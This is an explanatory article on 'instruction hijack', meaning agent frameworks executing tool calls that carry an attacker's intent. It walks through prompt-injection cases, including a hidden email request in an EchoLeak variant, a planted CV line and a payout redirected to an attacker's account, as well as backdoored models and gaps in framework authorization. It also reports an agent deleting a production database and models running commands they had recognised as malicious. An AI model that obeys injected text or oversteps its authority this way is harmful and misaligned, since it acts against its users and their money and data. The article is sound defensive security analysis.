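# Instruction hijack: how agent frameworks execute compromised model output

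## What instruction hijack is

Instruction hijack is a security failure in which the software that runs an AI agent carries out language-model output that expresses an attacker's intent instead of the user's. The attacker needs only some way to influence the output, not a password or access to the machine. Ordinary program code then acts on the output, using whatever access the user or the user's employer has given the agent. It can send a payment to the wrong account or email a private file to a stranger.

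### Models, frameworks and tool calls

A language model produces text but cannot act on it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into small steps. At each step, an algorithm takes a query and returns a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The program selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A chatbot repeats this procedure until it has produced whole sentences. Nothing in the procedure can open a file, send an email or move money, so a model that writes "I have deleted the folder" has not deleted it by writing that.

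An agent framework is the software around a model that lets it act. LangChain, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel are well-known examples. The framework assembles the text the model reads, including the user's request and a list of available functions. It then searches the model's output for a passage in an agreed format that names one of those functions. If it finds one, it runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. An agent is a model in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model writes. Villa and colleagues define an agent as a system whose inference "outputs a code to be executed in an environment".

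Programmers call the functions tools, and the passage that names one is a tool call. It usually takes the form of JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values. The function and the account number below come from a demonstration by Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a security audit of agent frameworks:

```json
{"name": "update_payout_account", "args": {"account": "acct_MERCHANT_001"}}
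```

This string has no effect until the framework looks up the named function and calls it with the given value. From then on, a merchant's earnings go to the specified account. The demonstration changes the value to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The function is the same and the argument is still a well-formed string, so a program that checks only those things will accept the call. Mellafe Zuvic therefore places the framework and its tools inside the application's trust boundary, and the model outside it.

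### Three conditions

An event counts as instruction hijack if a model's output expresses an attacker's intent, software interprets that output as an instruction, and the instruction runs with authority the attacker lacks.

The first concerns what the output expresses, regardless of the cause. The payout call above could come from an instruction hidden in a web page or from a model that someone tampered with during training. Mellafe Zuvic also separates the output from its cause, because the two kinds of compromise converge once there is a proposed tool call to run. The attacker doesn't have to take over everything the agent does. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents within bounds, considers agents that abandon the user's task entirely, deviate partway through, or perform unintended actions alongside the intended task. The last case is presumably the hardest for a user to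 notice, since the agent still does the work they asked for.

The second condition is interpretation: the model's text has consequences because a program treats it as instructions. The program might execute a tool call, pass a command to the operating system, run a database query or render a web page in a browser.

The third condition is that the agent uses authority the attacker lacks. Someone who tricks an agent into fetching a public web page gains very little, because anyone can do that. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor that sits outside the agent, describes the attacker's goal as an effect that the agent performs "with its own privileges on the attacker's behalf". The effects it lists include the theft of sensitive data, untrusted values in trusted arguments, state changes that no trusted party requested, and alterations that persist into later sessions.

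Three cases show where the edges lie.

Suppose first that an attacker gets a company's chatbot to display a false telephone number. The output expresses the attacker's intent, but this is not instruction hijack because no program acts on it. *Kairos* likewise excludes harm done by the agent's response text alone. A customer may believe the number and call it, and the harm may be serious, but in that case a person interpreted the output. The example depends on the web page only displaying the chatbot's answer. If the page treats the answer as page code, the answer can contain a script that the customer's browser runs, and the second condition is met.

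A model's own mistake is not instruction hijack either, but for a different reason. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by a co-lead of the agent-security work at OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes security standards), describes an incident at the coding company Replit in which an agent hallucinated a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted a production database. Software interpreted the output and the agent had real authority, but there was no attacker. Villa and colleagues would call this a safety problem, which concerns unintentional harm, rather than a security problem, which concerns malicious actors. The two can be hard to distinguish in an investigation. A deletion provoked by a planted sentence could leave the same database log as one caused by the model's own mistake, and someone would have to trace the text the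 model read to tell them apart.

The third case is an agent that sends a file to an attacker. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider emails an organisation and hides a request in the thread to reply with the full conversation and include earlier attachments. Later an employee makes a routine request for the assistant to summarise that thread. The assistant reads the hidden request with the other text, and its task shifts from summarising the messages to compiling them and sending them out. All three conditions hold, because the outgoing email is what the outsider wanted, software treated the model's output as an order to send it, and the assistant used the employee's permissions, which the outsider never had.

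### The confused deputy

The third condition describes a problem much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. One user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

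There was no faulty line of code to fix. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to do that. It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, but became wrong when the compiler received the licence.

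His diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the person who invoked it and the licence, and had no way to keep them apart. It meant to use the licence for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output, but it could not express either intention to the operating system. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", that is, say which of its two authorities it was using. Some applications soon needed more than two, and files were not the only things that needed protection. Hardy preferred what operating-system designers call a capability: a single reference that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a name. A user with no right to the billing records would have no such capability to hand over. (The "capability gating" of present-day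 agent frameworks is a different thing, a choice of which tools an agent may call at all.)

An agent framework is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds credentials for a mailbox or a payment service and receives a string that names a target, but nothing in the string shows who wanted the action. Mellafe Zuvic argues that a framework becomes a confused deputy when it checks only that the named tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, because the untrusted model then supplies both the action and the grounds for allowing it.

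The parallel is not exact, because the person giving the orders was the culprit at Tymshare but is innocent in the email case. The confusion at Tymshare was over whose authority a given order should use. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading web content, describes the ambiguity as being about what the principal (the person the agent works for) intended, whereas in the traditional case it was about which principal the deputy served. The agent cannot reliably tell a user's request to fetch a page from instructions inside the page.

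This makes Hardy's solution less effective for agents. The employee in the email case is entitled to read the messages and send mail, and has delegated both powers to the assistant, so the assistant already has every permission the theft requires. Narrower permissions would help, but something would still have to check that the employee wanted this particular use of them.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) concerns services that many customers share. An adversary shares the channel through which the agent receives its instructions, and the agent's choices are not deterministic. The paper therefore makes the worst-case assumption that the adversary fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments, and it requires the security goal to hold regardless. The advantage is that the guarantee does not depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

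Writers on agents also disagree about how much the phrase "confused deputy" covers. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has a narrow definition. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when an action reaches a target such that

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin \mathbf{R} \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in \mathbf{R},$$

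or in words, when the agent may use the resource and the user who set the task may not. The paper's example is an employee who asks for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, the agent has it for administrative work, and the agent answers. This is very close to Hardy's story. But the definition excludes the theft of the emails, because the employee whose assistant leaked them had every right to read them.

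*From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, uses the phrase more broadly, for any case in which adversaries manipulate input data so that a highly privileged agent executes malicious operations. It separately labels attacks that use a tool's intended functions for harm "tool abuse". The broad sense is more useful here. In that sense, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks it, so both the salary and email examples qualify. If the employee is deliberately seeking records they aren't allowed to see, the salary request also meets the three conditions for instruction hijack, with the employer as the injured party. More commonly, an outsider works against an innocent user, which is the case the short definition describes.

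### Other names for the same ground

"Instruction hijack" is not a standard term, and the closest term in the research literature means something different. Villa and colleagues use "instruction hijacking" for attacks on the prompt. Their category covers prompt injection, in which text from a user or a third party overrides the instructions that a model should follow, and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules. The attack succeeds when the model generates a result that violates its guidelines, even if no software runs that result, so the chatbot with the false telephone number could qualify. The category includes only attacks that happen while the model is in use and that last for a single interaction or session. Villa and colleagues classify poisoned training data and backdoors (behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that a chosen trigger sets off) as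 data corruption, regardless of what the model's output later causes.

Two of OWASP's categories partly overlap with instruction hijack. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. Its examples are mostly places where a program interprets a string, such as a system shell, a database query, a file path or a browser. The category matches the second condition well, and its first piece of advice, to treat the model like any other user and validate its responses, would apply to any agent framework.

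The category is wider than instruction hijack in that it doesn't require an attacker. In one of its scenarios, a user asks for a query that deletes every table in a database and receives it. The category is probably narrower in another respect, because much of the recommended treatment is encoding output correctly for its destination and keeping data separate from query code. Neither measure would catch the altered payout call, which is correctly encoded but contains the wrong account.

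OWASP has since moved the category down its list of risks for language-model applications. It ranked fifth in 2025 and, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, ranks tenth and last in the 2026 edition. "Excessive agency", which concerns how much power to act a developer has granted, now ranks third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the record of real incidents agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection for agents, so Bargury has a commercial interest in the claim, but the ranking itself suggests that attention has shifted towards the authority in the third condition.

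In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents, with "Agent goal hijack" as its first entry. The entry appears as "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in the release announcement. Sotiropoulos defines the risk as attackers manipulating an agent's natural-language input to alter its goals, and gives the stolen emails as his example. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) turns the entry into a test that an auditor could apply to an agent's records. The auditor looks for a goal that has drifted from the original request, traces it back to an untrusted source such as outside content, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent, and confirms that the changed goal drove later decisions and actions.

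That comes close to instruction hijack but requires a change of goal. When the agent still pursues the user's task and only an argument is wrong, OWASP's second agentic entry, tool misuse, fits better, and another entry covers unexpected code execution. A trade glossary, NHI Management Group's *Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01)*, gives "instruction hijacking" as another name for agent goal hijack, but Villa and colleagues mean something else by it.

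The differences matter most for a compromised model. Mellafe Zuvic considers a model with a backdoor whose trigger makes it emit a call that sends payouts to the attacker's account. For Villa and colleagues, this is data corruption. It fits agent goal hijack poorly, because the fault is in the model's weights and the attacker need not have rewritten the agent's goal in words. It is improper output handling only if failing to check the account number counts as a validation failure. It meets the three conditions for instruction hijack as soon as the framework runs the call.

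## From generated text to executed action

An agent framework runs the same steps whether the user or an attacker intended a tool call. The earlier call to `update_payout_account`, with the attacker's account `acct_ATTACKER_999` as its argument, shows what each step checks.

Payouts are a high-stakes example, but the path is the same for any tool. According to the survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), tools are ordinary capabilities such as web services, database queries, file operations and command-line programs. Its definition of a tool invocation covers any request made through a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit information. Reads and writes both need authorization, although their consequences differ.

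### The path of one tool call

The developer begins by declaring the tools. Each declaration gives a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. A declaration for the payout function could look like this:

```json
{"name": "update_payout_account",
 "description": "Change the account that receives the merchant's earnings",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
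                "properties": {"account": {"type": "string"}},
                "required": ["account"]}}
```

Developers don't always write the schema by hand. According to LangChain's *ToolNode* reference page, the component that runs tools in LangGraph (LangChain's library for building agent loops) accepts plain functions and infers schemas from them. If the function declares `account` only as a string, the schema won't restrict it any further.

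The list of tools can also vary between requests. The source code in LlamaIndex's *Agent Classes* combines the agent's own tools with any that a search component retrieves based on the user's message. If several agents work together, it may add a tool for handing the task to another agent. The resulting list limits which functions a call can reach, but it can't limit what the call contains because the model hasn't written it yet.

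The model then generates the call. In LangGraph's format, a call has a name, a set of arguments, an identifier that lets the framework match the result to the call, and a label marking it as a tool call. No field records which passage in the model's context led to the call, so a hijacked call has the same fields as a legitimate one.

Next, a parser turns the text into an object that a program can use. It finds where the call begins and ends and separates the function's name from its arguments. If the text doesn't fit the expected format, the parser produces no object and no function runs. The parser checks only syntax, and the object it produces shows little trace of having come from a model. LangGraph's component even accepts the same structure from a developer's code, for testing and for calls made by other software.

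The dispatcher looks up the name in a table of available tools. If the name isn't there, the dispatcher has no function to call. Mellafe Zuvic found that LlamaIndex then sends the model a message that the tool does not exist, and doesn't record a security event. It therefore handles an attacker's attempt to reach a forbidden tool the same way as a misspelled name. `update_payout_account` is in the table, so the lookup succeeds.

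A validator may then compare the arguments with the schema. It would reject a payout call with no account, or one with a list where the schema requires a string. LangGraph reports such a failure as an error object, which contains the tool's name, the arguments and the underlying validation error, according to LangChain's *ToolInvocationError*. By default the framework sends a description of the problem back to the model. This helps reliability because a model can often supply a missing field on its next attempt, but a hijacked model can use the same description to correct a malformed call. In this case the validator would find nothing to correct, because `acct_ATTACKER_999` is a string, as the schema requires.

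The framework then runs the function. LlamaIndex does this with `await tool.acall(**tool_input)`, where `tool_input` holds the model's arguments and the two asterisks unpack them into the function's parameters. The function uses whatever credentials the application has given it. A payment service that receives the request can check that the key sent with it is genuine and has permission to change accounts, but the key belongs to the merchant, so both checks succeed. This step accounts for a difference that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) describe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*: the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

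Developers can keep some arguments away from the model. In a LlamaIndex example, the application attaches a user's access token to a search function before giving it to the agent. The model sees only one argument in the schema, the question, and the application supplies the token when the function runs. A hijacked model can't substitute another person's token, but it can still write any question and have the search run with the original user's access. This technique suits values that the application already holds. It is less useful for a new payout account, which the caller has to supply.

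Finally, the result goes back to the model. This result may include text from strangers, such as the body of an email, so one tool call can influence the next. For the payout call, the result is probably a short confirmation. The account has already changed by then, so a check at this point could detect the theft but not prevent the change.

A model can also request several tools at once. The JavaScript version of LangChain's *ToolNode* runs them in parallel, so an unwanted payout change could run at the same time as the invoice lookup the user asked for.

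### Parsed text and native function calling

Early agents had a cruder parsing step. ReAct, a method published in 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a design for a runtime that controls agents, credits ReAct with making agents easier to interpret and better at some tasks. In agents built this way, reasoning and actions were in a single stream of text. Developers prompted the model to write each action in a set format, and a parser searched the text for that format. LangChain's classic path still has an output parser that turns model text into an `AgentAction` object with a tool name and an input.

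A parser that searches free text for actions can extract text that the model was only quoting. Suppose an agent summarises a web page that contains a line in the action layout, and the model copies the line into its summary. A parser that checks only layout will extract the line and pass it to the dispatcher.

Native function calling reduces this problem. The model's developer trains it to write tool calls in a dedicated format, and the service running the model returns them in a separate part of the response, so the framework no longer has to search through prose. Something still has to parse the model's text before the framework can receive a structured object, but much of that work has moved from the framework to the software that serves the model. Red Hat, which sells software for running models, points out that models differ in how they write tool calls. One format puts a JSON object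 inside a pair of XML-style tags, and a small formatting mistake can ruin the whole response.

Some of that software also constrains what the model can write. Before the model's next token is selected, the software can rule out any token that would make the output violate the schema. Let $S$ be the set of calls that fit the schema, and let $A$ be the set of calls that are authorised for this user at this moment. If the generation finishes normally, the constraint guarantees that the call $c$ satisfies

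$$c \in S.$$

The merchant needs the stronger condition

$$c \in S \cap A.$$

For the payout function, $S$ contains a call for every possible string, while $A$ may contain one call or none. The constraint prevents missing brackets and wrong types, but an attacker can still choose any well-formed call outside $A$.

A schema can also restrict which accounts are accepted. If a developer lists the permitted account numbers as the only allowed values, the validator will reject `acct_ATTACKER_999`. This is a reasonable precaution for a short list that rarely changes. But the protection would come from the list, not from the JSON format used to express it. The list is an authorization policy that somebody would have to write using information about the merchant and update whenever the permitted accounts changed. An application with many merchants would need a separate list for each of them.

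Mellafe Zuvic's tests with a simulated payment agent give some evidence that native function calling doesn't stop the attack. Latam-GPT, whose calls his software had to parse from text, attempted an unauthorised payout change in all ten trials. GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, which both used native function calling, also did so in all ten trials, expressing the attacker's request as a correctly formed native call. The scenarios differed and the samples were small, so the results can't show whether either format is safer. The tests used a mock payment system and counted attempts, not money lost.

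### Capability gating and per-call authorization

Frameworks can restrict agents at the lookup step through capability gating, which means choosing in advance which tools an agent may call. This is a strong control for tools the agent doesn't need, because an agent without a payout tool can't use that tool to redirect a payout, even if an attacker fully controls the model's output. But the decision is the same for every call to a given tool. Once `update_payout_account` is available, capability gating allows the call whether it specifies the merchant's account or the attacker's.

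Per-call authorization means deciding, for each tool call, whether these argument values are allowed for this user in this context. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the decision as a function:

$$\mathtt{authorize}(T, P, \Pi) \to (D, L)$$

Here $T$ is the tool call with its parameters and context. $P$ is what the paper calls an agent passport, a record of the agent's identity, capabilities and limits. $\Pi$ is a set of policy rules. The function returns a decision $D$ to allow, deny or escalate the call, and a signed log entry $L$. The same inputs must always produce the same decision, so no language model can take part in it. If the passport has expired or the policy is unavailable, the function must deny the call.

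Writing the schema check in the same style makes the difference easier to see:

$$\mathtt{validate}(T, \text{schema}) \to \{\text{valid}, \text{invalid}\}$$

This function has no input for the operator's policy or the person the agent is working for, so it returns "valid" for both the merchant's account number and the attacker's.

To reject the attacker's version, the framework would have needed a record of which merchant the session was serving and which accounts that merchant could legitimately use. In Mellafe Zuvic's example, the operator supplies this as a verified set containing only `acct_MERCHANT_001`. The framework can then simply check whether the account in the call is in that set. Keeping the set trustworthy is harder. He requires that no part of the policy come from model output, directly or indirectly, even while someone is drafting it before the agent runs. Otherwise the same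 injection that changes the account in the call might also add that account to the set.

The check will also reject some legitimate requests, because the function is meant to change the account. A merchant who opens a new bank account will ask the agent to use a number that isn't in the verified set. The merchant would have to verify that number through a route that bypasses the model before the operator could add it. The agent would then be choosing among accounts that someone had already approved. That seems a sensible restriction for payments, but it makes the agent somewhat less convenient.

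Another approach would be to check where the account number came from. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a system that checks whether every argument in a call is supported by the user's authorization, an audited history of earlier actions or a safe default. An account number typed by the merchant would presumably count as authorized, but one that appeared only in an email the agent had read would not. This check could accept a new account without a list prepared in advance, but it would need a record of how the number reached the call, which the ordinary tool-call object doesn't include.

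### An audit of three frameworks

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three widely used pieces of software: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, a library that lets agents use the payment company Stripe's services. He looked for a deterministic check, on by default, that examines the actual argument values after the model emits a tool call and before the action takes effect. The check also had to fail closed, meaning that it refuses the call if something goes wrong.

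The audit covers specific commits (saved versions of the code) so that anyone can inspect the same lines. These are `00ad96c` for LangChain, `bdb323e` for LangGraph, and `520aa4e` for LlamaIndex version 0.14.23. For the Stripe toolkit, they are `0b4961f` for the classic version and `f54c9e6` for the main one.

LangChain has two dispatch paths. In the classic path, the framework takes the tool name from the parsed `AgentAction`, looks it up in `name_to_tool_map` and calls `tool.run` with the model's input. The LangGraph path works on structured calls instead of parsed prose, but its central steps are much the same. In simplified form:

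```python
tool = tools_by_name.get(call["name"])
result = tool.invoke(call["args"])
```

The tool's shared base code checks the shape of the arguments "in common cases". Between that check and execution, Mellafe Zuvic found no default hook that checks the argument values against a policy. LangChain offers callbacks, functions that run when certain events occur, but he regards them as a way to observe calls, and a callback's return value can't be relied on to block one.

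LlamaIndex works similarly in its multi-agent workflow. It builds a table called `tools_by_name`, checks that the requested name exists and calls the tool with the model's arguments. The tool's `fn_schema` describes the shape of the arguments but doesn't authorise their values. LlamaIndex's published source code is consistent with this account of the final step, since the function that calls the tool passes on the argument dictionary without checking its contents.

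The Stripe toolkit differs slightly in that it mainly supplies payment functions for other frameworks to run. Its controls are a fixed list of allowed actions and the permissions of the restricted API key, which gives access to only part of a Stripe account. Stripe recommends using such a key, and its permissions determine which tools are available. Mellafe Zuvic found that, within those limits, the public code forwards the model's values for fields including amount, currency, customer, price, quantity and redirect address.

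He concluded that all three provide capability gating by default, and that none provides fail-closed authorization of concrete argument values by default.

He then tested the finding by running the payout example through LangChain. The test defined real LangChain tools on top of a mock merchant system and gave the framework a fixed output that proposed `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The normal dispatch path applied the change, while ScopeGate, a control he had written, blocked the identical call. A companion test reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex, but the paper describes no equivalent run for the Stripe toolkit, so the Stripe finding is based on reading the code. Because the model output was fixed in advance, the LangChain test shows only what the framework does with a hijacked call. The paper separately measures how often models produce such calls, using 27 models.

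One independent researcher did the audit, and he also offers a control to fill the gap he identified. That gives him some interest in finding the gap, though the pinned commits make his reading fairly easy to check. He examined only public source code, so he can't say what Stripe's remote servers might add. The three products he audited can't represent every agent framework, and later versions may differ from the commits he read.

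He claims neither a vulnerability in the usual sense nor a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws). He describes these as design choices that leave authorization to the integrator, the developer who builds an application with the framework. The problem arises when the integrator exposes tools with real effects and relies on the default dispatch path. An agent that can only look up the weather would have the same gap in its code, but exploiting it would do much less harm.

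Jin and colleagues similarly argue that research on tool use has focused more on whether models select the right action and complete the task than on the software boundary that authorises the action. They too are presenting their own system as an answer, so they have an interest in the claim, and they didn't repeat the audit.

### Approval hooks and newer defaults

In LangChain's current documentation, *Human in the loop* describes middleware, which is code that a developer inserts between the framework's own steps. This middleware can pause a tool call before it runs and wait for a person to respond. That person can approve the call, edit its arguments or reject it. If the tool exists to ask the user a question, the person can also answer in its place.

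The developer has to add the middleware and list the tools it should cover. Since LangChain 1.3.3, the developer can also attach a test that examines a call's arguments. For the payout tool, the test could trigger a pause whenever the account is outside the verified set. This is close to per-call authorization, except that the middleware sends the call to a person instead of refusing it.

The arrangement doesn't always fail closed. Tools that the developer leaves off the list run without review. The argument test also runs again when the agent resumes after a pause, and it must give the same result. If it now indicates that no review is necessary, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. This could happen if the test consults a list of accounts that changes during the pause.

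LangChain plans to make `per_call` mode the default in its next major release. In this mode, the middleware pauses separately for each call that needs review instead of batching them. An agent without the middleware will still have no review step. LangGraph's tool-running component also has a parameter, `wrap_tool_call`, that lets a developer wrap extra code around each call, but it defaults to `None`.

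LlamaIndex puts human approval inside the individual tool. In its *Human in the loop*, a sample function called `dangerous_task` sends out a question, waits for a named user to reply and proceeds only if the reply is "yes". A developer would have to add this confirmation to every tool that needed it. The sample question is only whether the user is sure they want to proceed. A payout tool would also need to show the account number, or the user might approve the change without knowing which account would be paid. The documentation also suggests that a separate agent could reply, which would replace the person's judgement with another model's.

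The defaults in these two frameworks therefore still match the audit's description, although developers now have reasonable places to add a check. Some of Stripe's services, however, do require approval by default. These controls run on Stripe's own servers, which the audit didn't cover.

Stripe has a remote server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a user who connects an agent with their own login may have to confirm certain actions in Stripe's dashboard, including creating a refund, sending money and converting currency. The requirement depends on the action as well as the tool's name. A single tool, `stripe_api_write`, can create refunds but can also make many other changes that don't require confirmation. A control based only on the tool's name would have to treat them all alike.

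Another set applies to API keys that a company has tagged as belonging to an autonomous agent. Stripe's *API keys* says these keys are automatically subject to approval rules. The default rules, listed in Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, cover refunds, subscription cancellations, payouts, currency conversions, and outbound payments and transfers. When an agent attempts one of these actions, Stripe returns an error and sends the request to a designated reviewer. Administrators can change or delete the default rules and add conditions, such as requiring approval only for refunds above a certain amount. From December 2026, the MCP server will refuse full-access keys and restricted keys without the agent tag, so more agents should come under these rules.

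Even so, the defaults don't fully cover the payout example. Among the actions Stripe lists, the closest match to `update_payout_account` is adding, updating or deleting a bank account. An administrator can require approval for this, but the default rules for agent keys don't. The default payout rule covers only actions taken with an agent-tagged key, so it would stop a payout that the agent itself created. But if the agent's key allowed it to change the bank account, a later payout started by the merchant's other software could still go to the attacker.

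## Why frameworks treat model output as the user's intent

Several features of agents make it understandable that LangChain and LlamaIndex omit the check on argument values by default, but none of these features is evidence that a particular call reflects what the user wanted.

### The only version of the request that software can run

When a user types "pay the plumber's invoice", the payment function needs a payee, an account and an amount. In most agents, only the model can supply these, by finding and reading the invoice. The framework treats the resulting tool call as the user's intent because it has no other version of the request that a program can run.

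OpenAI's guidance for its own models relies on the same division of labour. Its Model Spec sets out how the models should behave, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) states that in agentic settings they should fill in missing details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects. This is reasonable, because a user who had to supply every detail could just as easily fill in the payment form themselves. But it also means that the call contains some details the user never stated. The plumber's account number comes from a document that somebody else wrote, and the user may not look at it.

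This reason for trust holds for the call as a whole but is weaker for its individual parts. The application usually has facts that didn't come from the model, such as who has logged in, what they typed and which suppliers the business has paid before. It couldn't build the payment call from those facts, but it could check the call against them. If the business has paid the same plumber six times and the call gives a new account number, ordinary code can detect the difference.

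The model also does not control every field of a message. In the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), each message has a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), which the application sets. The model writes the content and usually fills in the recipient, the field that names the function to call. An assistant role normally means that a model wrote the message, although developers may also submit assistant messages that no model produced. In both cases, the role does not show whose wishes the message expresses.

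### No record of what caused the call

Let $u$ be the user's request and $d$ the other text in the model's context, such as emails, web pages and tool results. The model writes a tool call $c$ by sampling tokens from a probability distribution that depends on both:

$$c \sim P(c \mid u, d).$$

Two different sessions can produce the same $c$. In the first, a merchant asks the agent to move payouts to a new account, and $d$ is harmless. In the second, the merchant asks for a summary of the day's email, and one of the emails contains a planted instruction to move payouts to that account. The framework assembled the context, so it still has copies of $u$ and $d$, but it lacks the link between them and the call.

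The framework could search both texts for the account number. That would often work for a value the model copied exactly, but it would fail for one the model had calculated or reworded. It also wouldn't explain why the model's output included a change to the payout account.

The best-known statement of the underlying problem is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warned web developers against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison many of them find natural. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL where a website expects something like a surname. The website pastes the fragment into a query, and the database runs it.

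Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database determines the structure of the command before it fills the blank, so it treats anything the visitor types as a surname. This works because databases process commands and values differently.

A language model doesn't enforce a distinction between instructions and data. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score a CV against a list of requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model receives both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line as text from which it predicts the next token. Developers put markers between the speakers in a conversation, but *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Wu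 and colleagues, 2026) points out that the markers and the retrieved content end up in a single stream of tokens, so the markers don't strictly isolate that content.

Model developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions over text that merely looks like an instruction, and application developers can mark outside content as data. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But he argues that they add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't inherently have one, so it's quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. A measure that works nearly all the time is useful, but an attacker can keep trying different wordings.

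He says the developer's mistake is to handle the response as though a robust boundary had separated the application's request from the untrusted content. Agent frameworks make this mistake particularly clearly. The parser sorts the model's output into prose, which it displays or stores, and tool calls, which it runs. Ordinary code enforces this boundary between instructions and other text, but the parser sorts only by format, so a tool call that originated in a stranger's email runs just like one that originated with the user.

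Some of the lost information may be recoverable. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AttnLocate, a system that reads attention weights as the model writes a tool call. These weights are numbers that control how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. AttnLocate averages them within each layer, combines the layers with extra emphasis on those about two-thirds of the way up, and keeps the weights that connect the final tool call to the outside content. A small neural network then looks for the passage that guided the call. Finally, the system identifies who supplied that passage and compares the supplier's authority with the authority the action requires.

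In tests on ten agent configurations, the system caught 93.4% of unauthorized calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. Its AUROC was 0.956, meaning a randomly chosen hijacked call scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate call about 96% of the time. The guiding passages it marked overlapped with the true passages by an average of 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results are evidence that the model doesn't destroy all trace of the cause, but they don't give an ordinary framework a reliable label. At that error rate, an agent making 1,000 legitimate calls would set off about 67 false alarms. Gao and colleagues also caution that raw attention doesn't directly show influence, which is why they had to train a detector. The method also needs the model's attention weights. A company running an open model on its own machines can get them, and a model provider could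 offer the check as a service, but a framework that calls a commercial model over the internet normally receives only the finished text.

### Valid form and available tools

A call that names a real function and passes the schema check looks like one the developer meant to allow. In conventional software, that inference is often fairly safe. A payout function runs because a programmer wrote a line that calls it, probably after code that checks the user's permissions and asks for confirmation. The function itself may have no check because the earlier code has already authorised the call.

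An agent framework connects the same function to a model's output without the earlier code. The function still receives an account number of the right type, but no longer from code that had a reason to consider it permissible. The problem is easy to miss when a company adapts existing functions into tools, probably because nobody has changed the function and it still passes all its old tests.

The list of available tools encourages a similar inference. A developer who gave the agent a payout tool presumably wanted it to make payouts, but that permission covers the user's purposes and doesn't extend to a stranger's. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found something comparable in the models themselves. Five of the 18 models tested ran a harmful command after identifying it as malicious. The researchers call this a design flaw in which "capability implies permission".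 A framework that checks only whether a tool exists applies the same rule in code.

### The cost of asking

People use agents so that they don't have to perform each step themselves. To sort out one late delivery, an agent might search a mailbox, open eight messages, look up an order, check a courier's website and draft a reply. If the framework asked for approval before each step, the user would have to answer a dozen questions, mostly about whether the agent may read something. Many users would rather do the job themselves, and others would start clicking "yes" without reading the questions.

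This is a good reason not to ask the user about every action, but it doesn't justify never asking. Some actions can do much more harm than others. Opening the eighth message is easy to justify once the user has asked about the delivery, while a refund moves money. Stripe's default rules already require approval for an agent's refunds and payouts but not for most of its other requests. Many checks also don't need a person. For instance, a framework can compare an account with a list of approved ones and interrupt the user only if the account isn't on it.

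Letting the model decide when to ask the user is a weaker compromise. OpenAI wants its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. That should prevent many honest misunderstandings, but it offers less protection against a hijack, because text that gets a model to take an action can also get it to skip the question. Lupinacci and colleagues included an instruction not to ask for permission in one of their malicious messages.

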